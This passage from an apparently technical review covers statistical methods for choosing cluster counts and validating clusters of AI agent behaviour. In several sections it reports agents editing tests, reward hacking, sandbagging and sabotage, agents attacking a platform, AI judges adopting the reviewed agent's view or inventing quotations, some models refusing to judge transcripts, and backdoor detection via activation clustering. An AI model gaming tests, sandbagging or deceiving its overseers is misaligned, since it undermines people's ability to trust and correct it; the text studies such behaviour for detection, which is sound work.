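If a graph has k separate pieces, its Laplacian has exactly k zero eigenvalues. If a few weak links join the pieces, those k eigenvalues stay close to zero and the next one is clearly larger. The eigengap criterion therefore relies on the groups being almost disconnected. When groups overlap, the eigenvalues tend to rise gradually, with no obvious gap.

The analyst's choice of graph can also determine the number of clusters in advance. The stricter of the two neighbour graphs for the seven numbers leaves 30 unlinked. Its eigenvalues are 0, 0, 0, 3, 3, 3 and 3, so the largest gap gives k = 3. The looser graph links 30 to 11 and 12. Its eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2, 3, 3, 4 and 4, so the largest gap gives k = 2.

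### Stability under resampling

The criteria so far each contain some idea of what a good cluster looks like. Stability tries to avoid this. von Luxburg (2010), in *Clustering stability*, defines the instability of an algorithm as

$$\text{Instab}(k,n)=\mathbb E\big[d(C_k(S),C_k(S'))\big],$$

where $S$ and $S'$ are two samples of $n$ points from the same source, $C_k$ is the clustering that the algorithm produces, and $d$ measures how much two clusterings disagree. In practice the analyst draws random subsets of the data, clusters each with the same k, and averages the disagreement over all pairs. The subsets need to be neither too small, which destroys the structure, nor too nearly complete, which makes every result look stable.

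Instability tends to grow with the number of clusters, k, even in data with no clusters, so choosing the k with the lowest instability favours small values. To correct for this, some analysts divide the instability at each k by the instability on artificial data without clusters. In von Luxburg's experience this correction often made no difference, and in 2010 she knew of no thorough comparison of the many versions in use.

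More seriously, a wrong k can be stable. Suppose there are three groups, two of them close together, and k is 2. Merging the close pair gives a much lower error than any other option, so an algorithm that always finds the best answer will merge them in every large sample. In theory, such an algorithm becomes perfectly stable as the sample grows whenever there is a single best answer, whether or not k is right. It remains unstable only if several answers tie, for instance because the groups are arranged symmetrically.

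In practice, k-means doesn't always find the best answer, which helps reveal when k is too large. Some group then has to receive two centres, and different starts give the extra centre to different groups, so the results jump between local optima. For two well-separated bell-shaped groups on a line and suitable starting centres, there is a proof that k = 2 is stable and k = 3 is not. If k is too small, whether the result is stable can depend on small differences in the data. Stability is therefore better for detecting too many clusters than too few, and von Luxburg expects it to work only for compact groups and values of k around 10, not around 100.

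Tibshirani and Walther use a related test called prediction strength. The analyst divides the data in half and clusters both halves. For each cluster in one half, the analyst calculates the share of its pairs of points that the other half's centres also keep together. The analyst records the lowest share because an average could obscure a small, unstable cluster when the large ones are stable. Some resampling methods don't give such a definite number. *Simultaneous Estimation of Number of Clusters and Feature Sparsity* (2019) notes that one older method requires the user to inspect how the distribution of similarity scores changes with k.

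### Kleinberg's impossibility theorem

With so many criteria that fail in different ways, one might hope for a better rule that always works. Kleinberg (2002), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering*, proved that no rule can have three properties that each seem reasonable. A clustering function here takes the distances between points and returns a grouping, so it also decides how many groups there are. The properties are:

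- **Scale invariance:** multiplying all distances by the same positive number doesn't change the grouping.
- **Richness:** every possible grouping is the answer for some set of distances.
- **Consistency:** if distances inside the groups shrink and distances between groups grow, the grouping stays the same.

Richness means that some distances $d$ make the function put every point in its own group, and other distances $d'$ make it put all points in a single group. We can multiply $d'$ by a number large enough that every distance exceeds the corresponding one in $d$. Scale invariance means the function still returns a single group. But we can also get these enlarged distances by stretching $d$. Every distance in $d$ is between groups, so consistency requires the function to keep every point in its own group. The two results contradict each other if there are at least two points.

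Single linkage can satisfy any two of the three properties, depending on where the analyst stops merging. Stopping at k groups violates richness, because it rules out groupings with any other number of groups. Stopping at a fixed distance violates scale invariance, and stopping at a fixed fraction of the largest distance violates consistency.

The usual reply is that the properties are too strict, and that consistency is the most doubtful. Suppose points at 0, 1, 2 and 3 form one group, far from all others. Moving them to 0, 0.01, 1 and 1.01 only shrinks the distances inside the group, but it creates two tight pairs that a good method might well separate. Weaker versions of the properties can all hold together. If the analyst supplies k and richness is required only for groupings into k groups, single linkage satisfies all three. Clustering is therefore still possible, but the theorem rules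 out an automatic choice of k that meets every reasonable demand.

### Letting a model infer the number

A Dirichlet process mixture is a mixture model with no upper limit on the number of components. The user doesn't fix the number of clusters, and the model gives a probability for each possible number in the data, but these probabilities depend partly on a setting $\alpha$. Under the model's prior, each new point joins an existing cluster with probability proportional to the cluster's size, or starts a new one with probability proportional to $\alpha$. With $\alpha=1$ and 10,000 points, the expected number of clusters under the prior is about ten.

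Many researchers have used the number of clusters found by a Dirichlet process mixture to estimate the true number of groups, but this estimate can be wrong however much data the model is given. In *A simple example of Dirichlet process mixture inconsistency*, Miller and Harrison (2013) proved this for a simple case in which all the data come from one bell-shaped component of known width. As the amount of data grows, the model's probability for a single cluster approaches 0 instead of 1.

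The model fails to settle on a single cluster because there are so many ways to divide the data. Splitting one point off from the rest hardly worsens the fit, and with $n$ points there are $n$ ways to do it. Those splits alone keep the probability of a single cluster below about 74% as $n$ grows. Splitting off two or more points adds further alternatives, whose combined weight grows without bound. A companion paper, *Inconsistency of Pitman-Yor process mixtures for the number of components*, shows that the model also fails to settle on the true number for many other kinds of data, as does a wider family of mixtures.

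The model can still describe the overall distribution accurately, because the surplus clusters may be tiny. Ignoring tiny clusters often improves the count, but it could also discard the rare modes someone is looking for. Miller and Harrison recommend treating the number of components as an unknown with its own prior probabilities. *Bayesian nonparametric mixture inconsistency for the number of components* (2022) reports that such models converge to the true number under mild conditions. This guarantee holds only if the data come from a finite mixture of the assumed shape, which nobody can promise for transcripts or activations.

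### Methods without k

HDBSCAN and agglomerative clustering don't require k, but they do require another setting that determines the number of clusters. HDBSCAN found two clusters in the seven numbers with a minimum cluster size of 3 and none with 5. Analysts face the same kind of decision whether they set k, as Anthropic did for Clio, or try a range of minimum cluster sizes, as Zhong and colleagues did in Hodoscope.

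He, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from the Test*, show how much such a setting can matter. They tested reinforcement-learning agents, which learn by trial and error to collect rewards, on five simulated tasks such as balancing a pole on a cart (CartPole) and making a two-legged robot walk (Walker2D). For each task, they trained a second agent, the challenger, on records of the tested agent's behaviour. They recorded an "optimality bug" whenever the challenger earned more reward than the tested agent from the same starting position. Most of these bugs were probably runs that could have gone better rather than crashes.

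They then clustered the tested agent's trajectories from those positions and treated each cluster as a behavioural pattern. They compared trajectories using dynamic time warping, a distance that can align sequences of different lengths by stretching or compressing time. They used agglomerative clustering and cut the tree at 0.10, 0.20 or 0.30 of the largest merge distance. The counts are averages over five repetitions.

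| Task | Optimality bugs | Clusters at 0.10 | At 0.20 | At 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 105.6 | 100.2 | 25.4 | 3.8 |
| MountainCar | 3,752.0 | 4.2 | 3.2 | 3.0 |
| Acrobot | 5,450.0 | 279.0 | 130.6 | 54.8 |
| Hopper | 1,738.8 | 1,029.8 | 93.8 | 56.6 |
| Walker2D | 1,543.2 | 1,505.6 | 1,111.2 | 445.2 |

He and colleagues prefer this method to k-means because it sets no target number and lets the clusters "emerge naturally" once the analyst has chosen a threshold. But the threshold controls the number of clusters much as k does. The CartPole agent has 100 behavioural patterns at one threshold and 4 at another. At 0.10, CartPole and Walker2D have almost as many clusters as bugs, so the clustering has hardly grouped anything. Changing the threshold can also reverse comparisons between tasks. Hopper has nearly four times as many patterns as Acrobot at 0.10 but fewer at 0.20.

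MountainCar is the exception, because thousands of trajectories fall into three or four clusters at every threshold, which He and colleagues attribute to the task's simple states and few possible actions. That count is therefore a finding about the agent, whereas the count of 100 for CartPole depends on the threshold.

A relative threshold also makes every cluster depend on the most extreme data. With single linkage on the seven numbers, the largest merge distance is 18, so a cut at 0.30 of that distance falls at 5.4 and leaves three groups. If the last agent had run its tests 60 times instead of 30, the cut would fall at 14.4 and the two triples, which join at 8, would become one group, even though nothing about those six agents had changed. This is the failure of consistency in Kleinberg's theorem.

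### A true number or a useful resolution

One of two defensible aims in choosing k is to estimate how many modes the system has. This makes sense if there is reason to believe the modes are separate, for example because an agent must either edit the tests or leave them alone. It requires a stated model of what a mode looks like in the data, and the estimate is only as good as that model. BIC, the gap statistic and mixtures with a prior on the number of components suit this aim.

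The other aim is to choose a level of detail that helps a reader. Someone who has time to read 400 transcripts and wants to read ten per cluster can use about 40 clusters, whatever the true number is. Hawasly and colleagues chose their 600 clusters on similar grounds. An analyst with this aim should make clear that they chose k rather than found it in the data.

For most unlabelled behaviour the second aim is easier to defend, because modes are often nested. Cheating on a coding task is one mode for someone asking whether an agent cheats, but at least four for someone trying to stop it. In data that Schubert generated with 25 clusters, k = 8 gave the largest structural improvement, k = 21 separated all groups except those that touched, and k = 25 recovered the original groups. He concludes that clustering has no optimal solution and may give several interesting ones. Von Luxburg similarly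 calls it "pretty useless" to ask whether a data set has 100 or 105 clusters.

Reporting results for a range of k serves both aims better than reporting a single value. The analyst clusters the data at, for example, k = 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80, with enough restarts at each, and matches every cluster to its closest counterpart at the next value, using the same overlap score used to compare restarts. A group may persist almost unchanged, split into parts that lie mostly inside it, or disappear as its members scatter over several new clusters.

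In the seven numbers, {30} is a cluster at every k from 2 upwards, and the other six split into the two triples at k = 3. The splits at k = 2 and k = 3 both fall at wide gaps. At k = 4 one triple has to break, and four splits are equally good, so there is no reason to interpret the one the algorithm returns.

If scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, k-means with k = 2 places the border between clusters at 0.5. With k = 3, the borders are at 1/3 and 2/3, and the middle cluster takes points from both of the earlier clusters. Borders that move each time k changes are a sign that k-means is dividing a continuous range.

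This check works for k-means and mixtures because they fit the data afresh at each k. Agglomerative clusters always nest because a lower cut of the tree can only divide the groups from a higher one, so their nesting is not evidence that the groups are real. For a tree, the analyst can measure how far the cut can move before a group splits or merges. For HDBSCAN, the analyst can vary the minimum cluster size. The range of k should extend well past the number of modes anyone expects, since a small group may separate only at a high k.

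## Testing whether a cluster is a real mode

A cluster that reappears after every restart and over a wide range of k may still be an arbitrary piece of continuous data, or it may group runs by task instead of behaviour. Analysts can rule out such explanations with further tests. The easiest use only the numbers used for clustering, while the hardest require someone to read the runs or change what the model does.

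### Comparison with data that have no clusters

The dip test works on a single coordinate. It measures the largest gap between the cumulative distribution of the data and that of the closest distribution with one peak. If samples of the same size from a uniform distribution almost never produce a gap that large, the data probably have more than one peak. A uniform distribution counts as having one peak, so the test usually finds no groups in the ten thousand evenly spread scores that k-means cuts in half. The test is poor at finding rare modes, because twenty unusual runs among 10,000 can widen the gap by at most 0.002, and chance alone usually produces a larger gap.

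Activations have many coordinates, so the analyst first projects the points onto a line, often the one through two cluster centres. This can produce two peaks even when the data has only one mode. Suppose 200 runs have 10,000 coordinates of pure noise, and the analyst splits them at random into two equal groups. On the line through the two averages, the groups lie about 14 standard deviations apart, because each run shifts its own group's average towards itself. New runs from the same source would form a single peak on that line. The analyst should therefore choose the line using one half of the data and run the dip test on the other half.

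SigClust tests a division into two clusters in all dimensions at once. It uses the cluster index, which is the squared error around the two centres as a share of the squared error around the overall mean $\bar x$:

$$\text{CI}=\frac{\sum_{i\in C_1}\lVert x_i-c_1\rVert^2+\sum_{i\in C_2}\lVert x_i-c_2\rVert^2}{\sum_{i}\lVert x_i-\bar x\rVert^2}.$$

A low value means tight, distant clusters. Keefe and Marron (2023), in *Powerful Significance Testing for Unbalanced Clusters*, describe the procedure:

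1. Divide the real data into two clusters and calculate the index.
2. Estimate how widely the data vary along each principal direction.
3. Draw 100 or 1,000 artificial data sets of the same size from a single bell-shaped cloud with those widths.
4. Run k-means with k = 2 on each artificial set and calculate its index.
5. Find the share of artificial sets with an index at least as low as the real one. A very small share is evidence against a single cloud.

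The widths have to match because a long, thin cloud has a low index even without clusters. The widths are hard to estimate when there are more coordinates than runs. *Significance Analysis of High-Dimensional, Low-Sample Size Partially Labeled Data* (2015) reports that one common estimate can make SigClust find clusters far too easily. Huang, Liu and colleagues developed a better estimate in *Statistical Significance of Clustering using Soft Thresholding* (2013).

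Passing SigClust shows only that the data don't form a single bell-shaped cloud. Splitting a large one-dimensional bell-shaped sample in half gives an index of about 0.36, and splitting the evenly spread scores in half gives 0.25, so SigClust would favour two clusters in the scores although they contain none. *Non-Parametric Cluster Significance Testing with Reference to a Unimodal Null Distribution* (2016) calls SigClust unsuited to data that aren't normally distributed, and proposes comparing them with other single-peaked data.

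SigClust can also miss a small, distinct group. Keefe and Marron applied it to the activity of 12,478 genes in 551 kidney tumours. The two k-means clusters passed, with an index 11.8 standard deviations below the average for the artificial data. Three other tumours lay far from the rest and might have been a rare subtype, but k-means didn't isolate them with k = 2 or k = 3. When Keefe and Marron separated them by hand, the index was near 1, the worst possible value, because three points contribute almost nothing to either sum.

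The remedy is to divide each cluster's contribution by a power of its size:

$$\text{WCI}_g=\frac{\sum_j |C_j|^{-g}\sum_{i\in C_j}\lVert x_i-c_j\rVert^2}{\sum_j |C_j|^{-g}\sum_{i\in C_j}\lVert x_i-\bar x\rVert^2}.$$

With $g=0$ this is the ordinary index, and larger values of $g$ give small clusters more influence. The three tumours passed the test with this change. Keefe and Marron recommend trying 0, 0.25 and 0.5, because $g=1$ tends to separate one or two outliers regardless of the data. Even a strongly significant result doesn't show that the three tumours have the same disease.

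The gap statistic compares a measure of clustering with its value on artificial data. An analyst can do the same with other measures, such as the mean silhouette or the number of HDBSCAN clusters, using artificial points with the same covariance as the real ones.

### Recurrence in new data

A cluster may also appear in the sample by chance. To check this, the analyst fixes the representation, cluster centres and cluster descriptions using one part of the data, then assigns new runs to those clusters. The new members should fit the description as well as the old ones did. A stricter version also clusters the new data from scratch, as the prediction-strength test does.

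If an analyst splits the data in two and both parts contain runs on the same tasks, a cluster can recur in both just because the tasks do. It is better to put all the runs from a given task or user in the same part.

If a rare cluster doesn't recur in a second sample, that is weak evidence against it being a real mode. If a mode makes up 0.2% of runs, a second sample of 1,000 runs has a 14% chance of containing no examples of it, and will often contain too few to form a cluster.

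### Ruling out topic, length and prompt wording

Farquhar and colleagues' "Banana" clusters would recur in any new sample whose prompts contain the same added words. To check whether a cluster has a similar explanation, an analyst can train a simple classifier to predict membership from the task, run length, model and prompt wording. If the classifier is almost perfectly accurate, the cluster may reflect only those features. The analyst then compares members with non-members that have the same task and prompt.

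A cluster that looks like a cheating mode may just be a group of runs on the same hard task. Suppose agents edit their tests in 30% of the runs in a cluster and 3% of all runs. If 90% of the cluster comes from one hard task, and agents edit the tests in a third of all runs on that task and never on the others, the cluster's 30% rate is exactly what we would expect from its share of runs on that task.

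Sometimes the experimenter can remove a giveaway from the data. METR (2025) did this in MALT, a collection of 10,919 agent transcripts labelled for misbehaviour. To obtain examples of sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), METR instructed a model to sabotage its work. The model's written reasoning often mentioned the instruction, so METR had another model delete those mentions. METR had the reasoning from honest runs edited in the same way, so that signs of editing wouldn't distinguish the two groups.

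Controlling for too much can hide a real mode. An agent that cheats early may finish quickly, so comparing only runs of equal length could remove the difference the analyst is looking for. Task and prompt are safe to control for because they come before the behaviour. It is better to report results both with and without controlling for length.

### Recovering planted modes

An experimenter can test the clustering procedure, rather than an individual cluster, by planting a known mode in the data and checking whether the procedure finds it. Anthropic did this when it tested Clio on synthetic conversations. The person searching for the mode shouldn't know what it is. Sam Marks describes an exercise of this kind, in which teams of researchers investigated a model without knowing the hidden objective it had learned in training.

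Much of the quantitative evidence comes from slice discovery, a line of research from the early 2020s, mostly on image classifiers. A slice is a set of inputs that share some feature, such as X-rays of collapsed lungs without a chest drain. Slice-discovery methods cluster a classifier's inputs to find slices where it makes unusually many errors.

Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022) tested their method, Domino, on 1,235 cases built from photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. Each case had at least one known slice, meaning a group of inputs on which the classifier did badly, because the slice was rare in training, had many wrong labels or broke a pattern that the classifier relied on. Domino converts inputs into embeddings using a model trained on images or recordings paired with text. It then fits a Gaussian mixture to the embeddings, the correct labels and the classifier's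 predictions together, so that each cluster tends to contain one kind of error. Domino found 36% of the slices, while earlier methods found at most 23%. Eyuboglu and colleagues warned that such tools could give users "a false sense of security" about slices the tools miss.

A classifier trained on real photographs also has weaknesses that nobody planted, so a discovery that looks false may be a real weakness. To avoid this problem, Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022) generated simple images of squares, circles and other shapes for *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*. They trained classifiers to fail on chosen combinations of features by mislabelling those images in training, then confirmed that the classifiers were almost always right on the other images. They repeated the experiment with photographs of everyday scenes.

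| Method | Planted blind spots found, synthetic images | Planted blind spots found, photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Barlow | 43% | 9% |
| Spotlight | 79% | 14% |
| Domino | 64% | 38% |
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 48% |

All four methods found fewer blind spots in the photographs, even though the standard was more lenient. A method had to cover 50% of a blind spot with clusters at least 50% pure, while both thresholds were 80% for the synthetic images. PlaneSpot, Plumb and colleagues' own method, clusters a two-dimensional map of the classifier's activations together with the classifier's confidence. It did best despite the general advice against clustering such maps. *Error Discovery by Clustering Influence Embeddings* (2023) later used the synthetic test to compare a newer method with PlaneSpot.

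Every method found a smaller share of the blind spots when a classifier had more of them, often because the method merged several into one cluster. Most methods also did worse on blind spots that were more specific and therefore rarer.

Success with known categories doesn't show that a procedure will find unknown ones, and nobody can count the unknown modes it has missed. Experimenters can plant only behaviours they can describe, and these may be easier to separate with embeddings trained on human text. Experimenters also use planted examples to choose a method's settings. Plumb and colleagues found that two settings with nearly the same average performance differed considerably on blind spots of different specificity.

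Planted behaviour can also differ from natural behaviour. Plumb and colleagues leave open whether blind spots created with wrong labels resemble those that arise naturally. The UK's AI Security Institute raises the same concern about an experiment in which models hid their abilities unless given a password, because real sandbagging may look different. Failing to find a planted mode is more informative than finding one, because a procedure that misses an obvious mode making up 0.5% of runs will probably also miss a subtle one of the same size.

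### How language models name a cluster

Before anyone can use a cluster, someone has to describe what its members have in common, and a language model often does this. It receives perhaps ten or twenty members, sometimes with a few nearby non-members for contrast, and writes a short name and description. Because the request implies that the examples share something, the model will usually produce a plausible name even for a random group.

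A small sample can miss part of the cluster. If agents edit their tests in 5% of a cluster's runs, ten random members will include no such runs 60% of the time. Choosing the members nearest the centre can make missing them more likely. A name can also be true of the whole cluster but hide an important difference. For example, "resolving test failures" describes both an agent that repairs its code and an agent that deletes the failing test.

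Domino names a slice by taking its average embedding, subtracting the average for the slice's main class, and picking the phrase closest to the result from a list of thousands. For photographs, the right name or a synonym ranked first for 35% to 41% of the planted slices, depending on their type, and in the top ten for 49% to 57%.

People find the task difficult too. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, asked 15 computer science students to look at groups of 20 photographs and describe where an object detector was failing. Some groups came from Domino or PlaneSpot, and others were random samples of the detector's mistakes. The students didn't know which method had produced each group. The researchers then collected new photographs that matched each description, and counted the description as correct if the detector was at least 20 percentage points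 less accurate on them than on the same object in general.

By this standard, 73% of the descriptions based on Domino's groups were correct, compared with 49% for PlaneSpot's groups and 35% for the random mistakes. Only Domino's advantage over the random mistakes was statistically significant, so clustering clearly helped with only one of the two methods.

How well a description fitted the group did not predict whether it was correct. Of the descriptions that matched at least 15 of the 20 photographs, 60% were correct, almost the same as the 61% for all descriptions based on Domino and PlaneSpot. Slice-discovery methods look for errors, which can explain this result. Plumb and colleagues give the example of a classifier that correctly labels 90% of photographs showing both zebras and people. A method could return only the 10% that the classifier gets wrong, and a reader would conclude that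 it always fails on such photographs.

Readers also disagreed with one another. Three students saw each group, and all three gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the groups from Domino and PlaneSpot. For 30% of the groups, all three descriptions were different.

### Testing a name with a blind judge

A cluster's name should let someone recognise members that were not used to choose the name. To test this, the analyst sets aside some members and non-members before naming the cluster. The non-members should include runs from neighbouring clusters and runs on the same tasks as the members, since unrelated runs would be too easy to reject. A judge, either a person or a language model, is given the name and description, sees the runs one at a time in random order, and decides whether the description applies to each.

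The pattern of errors can show what is wrong. Suppose there are 100 members and 100 non-members:

| Members accepted | Non-members accepted | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 5 | The name fits the cluster |
| 90 | 85 | The name is too general |
| 50 | 2 | The name fits only part of a mixed cluster |

The judge shouldn't see anything that reveals the expected answer. In *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026), an experiment on whether AI agents copy cheating from one another, the model judges did not see the agent's model name, the experimental condition or the instruction that told the agent about monitoring.

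Two of these judges decided whether each cheating agent had claimed that cheating was normal. They agreed in 93% of cases, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.52. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance, then

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}.$$

The two figures imply a chance agreement of about 85%. The claim was uncommon, so judges who mostly answered "no" would often agree by chance. For rare behaviours, percentage agreement alone makes judges look more reliable than they are.

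### How accurate AI judges are

METR built MALT to measure how well language-model judges detect misbehaviour in agents' transcripts. The best judges reached an AUROC of 0.96 for reward hacking and 0.91 for sandbagging. AUROC is the probability that a judge gives a randomly chosen bad run a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen good one. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of good runs, the best judges caught 80% to 90% of the bad ones.

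Hall and Thompson (*How reliably can AI audit AI?*, 2026) repeated the tests with newer models, including GPT-6 Astra. At the same false-positive rate, the strongest judges caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging. Fable 5 and Opus 5 refused to judge the transcripts. Hall and Thompson conclude that AI judges are very useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is, but not yet good enough for work that requires catching nearly every case.

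An estimate of how common a behaviour is inside a cluster is what the analyst needs here. If a judge catches a share $t$ of the real cases and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the others, it will flag a share $q=tp+f(1-p)$ of a cluster in which the true share is $p$. Therefore

$$p=\frac{q-f}{t-f}.$$

Suppose a judge catches 90% of real cases ($t=0.9$) and wrongly flags 5% of other runs ($f=0.05$). If it flags 31% of a cluster's runs, the true share is also about 31%. But if the true share is 1%, the judge will flag nearly 6% of the runs, and only 15% of those flagged will be real cases. With the weaker auditors in *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026), only about 1.6% of the flagged runs would be real cases at the same true share.

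The correction works only if $t$ and $f$ are accurate for the runs being judged. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) argues that a judge's error rates can depend on the transcripts it reads, so rates measured on one agent may not apply to another. The analyst should therefore have people check a random sample from the cluster itself.

MALT may also overstate how well judges would perform in practice. METR found its natural examples of reward hacking partly by looking at suspicious scores and searching for keywords, which may have missed subtle cases. The examples of prompted sandbagging are often obvious. METR considers strong results on MALT neither sufficient nor necessary for detecting real-world risks.

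A model judge's accuracy also depends on the question. For *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), three people labelled 200 samples of coding agents' work. Model judges agreed well with them on narrow questions, such as which files an agent had read, but struggled to decide whether the agent had followed its instructions, which meant tracking every action in a long log. A cluster name such as "edits files in the test folder" is therefore easier to test than "ignores the user's intentions".

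Asking the same judge again is a weak check. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) cites large evaluations in which judges' repeated verdicts agreed at a level above 0.95 but were still systematically biased. Requiring a supporting quotation helps only if software confirms that the quotation is in the transcript. In early tests for *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents* (2026), one judge invented quotations for most of the attacks it called successful.

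Judges can also accept an agent's own account of its actions. METR used AI models to analyse about 1,300 transcripts after OpenAI agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in 2026. According to Hall and Thompson, METR warned that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the perspective of the agent it was reviewing. Human reading can make up for some of these weaknesses. When Anthropic tested its auditing methods on three models trained as saboteurs, an automated auditor working alone exposed one. A person who read some of the most suspicious transcripts provided the evidence needed to catch the other two.

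### Changing the model or its situation

If blind readers can recognise a cluster's members, the runs share a behaviour. This still doesn't show that the activations used for the clustering help to cause it. Researchers can test this by steering, which means changing a model's activations during a run. The simplest steering direction is the difference between two averages,

$$v=\bar h_{\text{cluster}}-\bar h_{\text{other}},$$

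where the second average comes from runs outside the cluster on the same tasks. The researcher adds $\alpha v$ to the activations at the same layer during new runs, increases $\alpha$ gradually, and has a blind judge count how often the behaviour appears. Subtracting $v$ from runs that would normally show the behaviour should make it less common.

Any large change to the activations can disrupt a model, so the experiment needs controls. Suppose steering along $v$ raises the rate of test edits from 2% to 40%, while random vectors of the same length leave it near 2%. That would be good evidence that the direction of $v$ influences test editing. If the random vectors also raised the rate to 40%, or if the agent could no longer write working code, we would learn little about the cluster.

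Successful steering shows that a direction can produce the behaviour, but the model may produce it in another way without steering. If steering fails, the cluster may still be meaningful, because the activations may reflect the behaviour without causing it, or the cause may lie in a different layer.

A researcher can test a cluster of transcripts by changing the agent's situation, since there is no direction to add to the model's activations. If the agents in a cluster seem to edit tests because the tests are faulty, repairing the tests should make the behaviour rarer, and adding faults to the tests in other tasks should make it more common. Changing only file names or the task's subject should have little effect.

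## Modes found by clustering a model's internal activity

Researchers first clustered the internal activity of neural networks to catch specific faults. One such fault is poisoned training data, where an attacker adds a small mark to some training examples and gives them a false label, so that the trained network gives that label to anything with the mark. In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018), Chen and colleagues collected the activations for all training examples with the same label and split them into two groups. In a poisoned class, the marked examples tended to form their own group. The method also splits a clean class in two, so someone still had to check whether the smaller group was suspicious.

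In *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2019) applied spectral clustering to relevance maps, which show how much each part of an image contributed to a classifier's decision. The clusters revealed that one classifier recognised horses partly by a source tag printed on many of the photographs. The test photographs had the tag too, so the classifier's accuracy did not reveal the problem.

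Michaud and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, clustered gradients in language models to look for separate skills. The gradient for a token shows how a small change in each weight would alter the loss, the penalty for predicting that token badly. Tokens with similar gradients depend on the weights in similar ways, so predicting them may draw on the same skill. But many of the clusters have a simpler description. Michaud and colleagues noted that in most clusters the model is predicting the same token each time, as Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Spectroscopy*. Line breaks in text of limited width were an exception, because predicting them takes more than recognising the previous word.

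### Three proposed kinds of sycophancy

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to put agreeing with users ahead of accuracy. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, asked whether it is one behaviour or several. Drawing on personality psychology, they proposed three modes: agreeing out of warmth, agreeing to win approval and agreeing to avoid conflict.

They wrote a persona for each mode, plus a neutral one, to put in the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user's message. They also used GPT-4o-mini to generate 948 situations with social pressure to agree, such as a manager asking an employee to approve misleading figures. They then ran Google's Gemma-2-9B-it on every situation with each of the four personas, for a total of 3,792 prompts, and recorded the activation at the last token of each prompt in six layers.

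The raw activations mostly reflected what the prompts had in common. Two personas reading the same situation had a cosine similarity of about 0.99. To isolate the effect of a persona, the researchers subtracted the activation for the neutral persona in the same situation:

$$\delta_k^i=h_k^i-h_{\text{neutral}}^i,$$

where $h_k^i$ is the activation for persona $k$ in situation $i$. At layer 18, k-means with k = 4 reproduced the four conditions perfectly, with an ARI of 1.000. It did so both on the main data and on the fifth of the situations that the researchers had held out.

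The clustering recovered known conditions more than it discovered new ones. All 948 prompts for a persona contained identical persona text, and any fixed text may shift the activations in a constant direction. K-means could then separate the prompts by their text, as it separated "Banana" from "Shed", whether or not the model had different ways of being sycophantic. Subtracting the neutral activation also makes the neutral group easier to separate, because the neutral activation minus itself is always zero, which reduces that group to a single point.

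The researchers also knew that k should be 4. Without that information, HDBSCAN gave less consistent results:

| Layer | k-means | Spectral clustering | HDBSCAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 1.000 | 0.751 | 1.000 |
| 22 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.714 |

Merging two of four equally large groups gives an adjusted Rand index of 0.714. Jain and colleagues confirm that HDBSCAN merged warmth with conflict avoidance at layer 22, so an analyst who looked only at that layer, without knowing the conditions, would have reported three groups.

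Jain and colleagues anticipated the objection about persona text. They wrote 80 more scenarios with no persona, 20 for each mode and 20 neutral ones, and relied on the situation to bring out the mode. A probe at layer 18 then identified the correct mode in 58 of 60 scenarios (96.7%). They trained this probe with labels, so its accuracy doesn't show that clustering would have found the groups.

Each mode also had its own type of scenario. The warmth scenarios had a vulnerable person seeking reassurance, the approval scenarios offered a promotion or higher status, and the conflict scenarios had an angry opponent. A probe could score well by detecting these subjects, even if the model agreed in the same way every time. The researchers acknowledge that the separation between modes may reflect regularities in the scenarios' wording.

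The researchers ran a harder test by training the probe on the persona prompts and applying it to the scenarios without personas. At layer 18 its accuracy was 35%, where chance is 33%. They then standardised the two data sets separately, which removed the constant shift caused by the persona text. Accuracy rose to 58% at layer 18 and 82% at layer 22, the best of the six layers. This is the study's best evidence that the two settings have something in common, but what they share could be subject matter. The conflict-avoiding persona's text mentions backlash and disapproval, and its scenarios contain threats of anger and retaliation.

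Jain and colleagues argue that the activations contain differences that are hard to see in the answers. GPT-4o-mini, judging from the answers alone, identified the right persona 57.8% of the time. Chance was 20%, since there were five options, including a persona designed to resist sycophancy. It recognised the conflict-avoiding persona only 18.7% of the time and usually mistook it for the warm one. But the activations came from a model that had just read the persona, which GPT-4o-mini was not shown. A judge that could see the whole prompt would have had little trouble identifying the persona.

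They also found that the neutral activations' nearest neighbours belonged to the conflict-avoiding persona in 84.7% of cases, and concluded that the model is conflict-avoiding by default. However, they looked for neighbours only among the three sycophantic personas, so one of them had to be nearest. The conflict-avoiding persona may have been nearest most often because its text changes the activations least.

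Jain and colleagues took eight main directions for each mode and added them to neutral runs at layer 18. On average, this recovered 98% of the change in behaviour for approval-seeking, 86% for warmth and 40% for conflict avoidance. The last two figures are unreliable because their standard deviations were more than twice the full effect. Removing such directions from runs with a persona had less than 7% of the effect of removing the layer's whole output. The directions can therefore help produce at least the approval-seeking behaviour, but the model doesn't depend on them. The researchers have not yet tested whether steering can turn one kind of sycophancy into another.

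The study provides good evidence that Gemma represents the persona it has been given. It doesn't establish that the model has three kinds of sycophancy when nobody assigns it a persona.

### Reasoning sentences with no known groups

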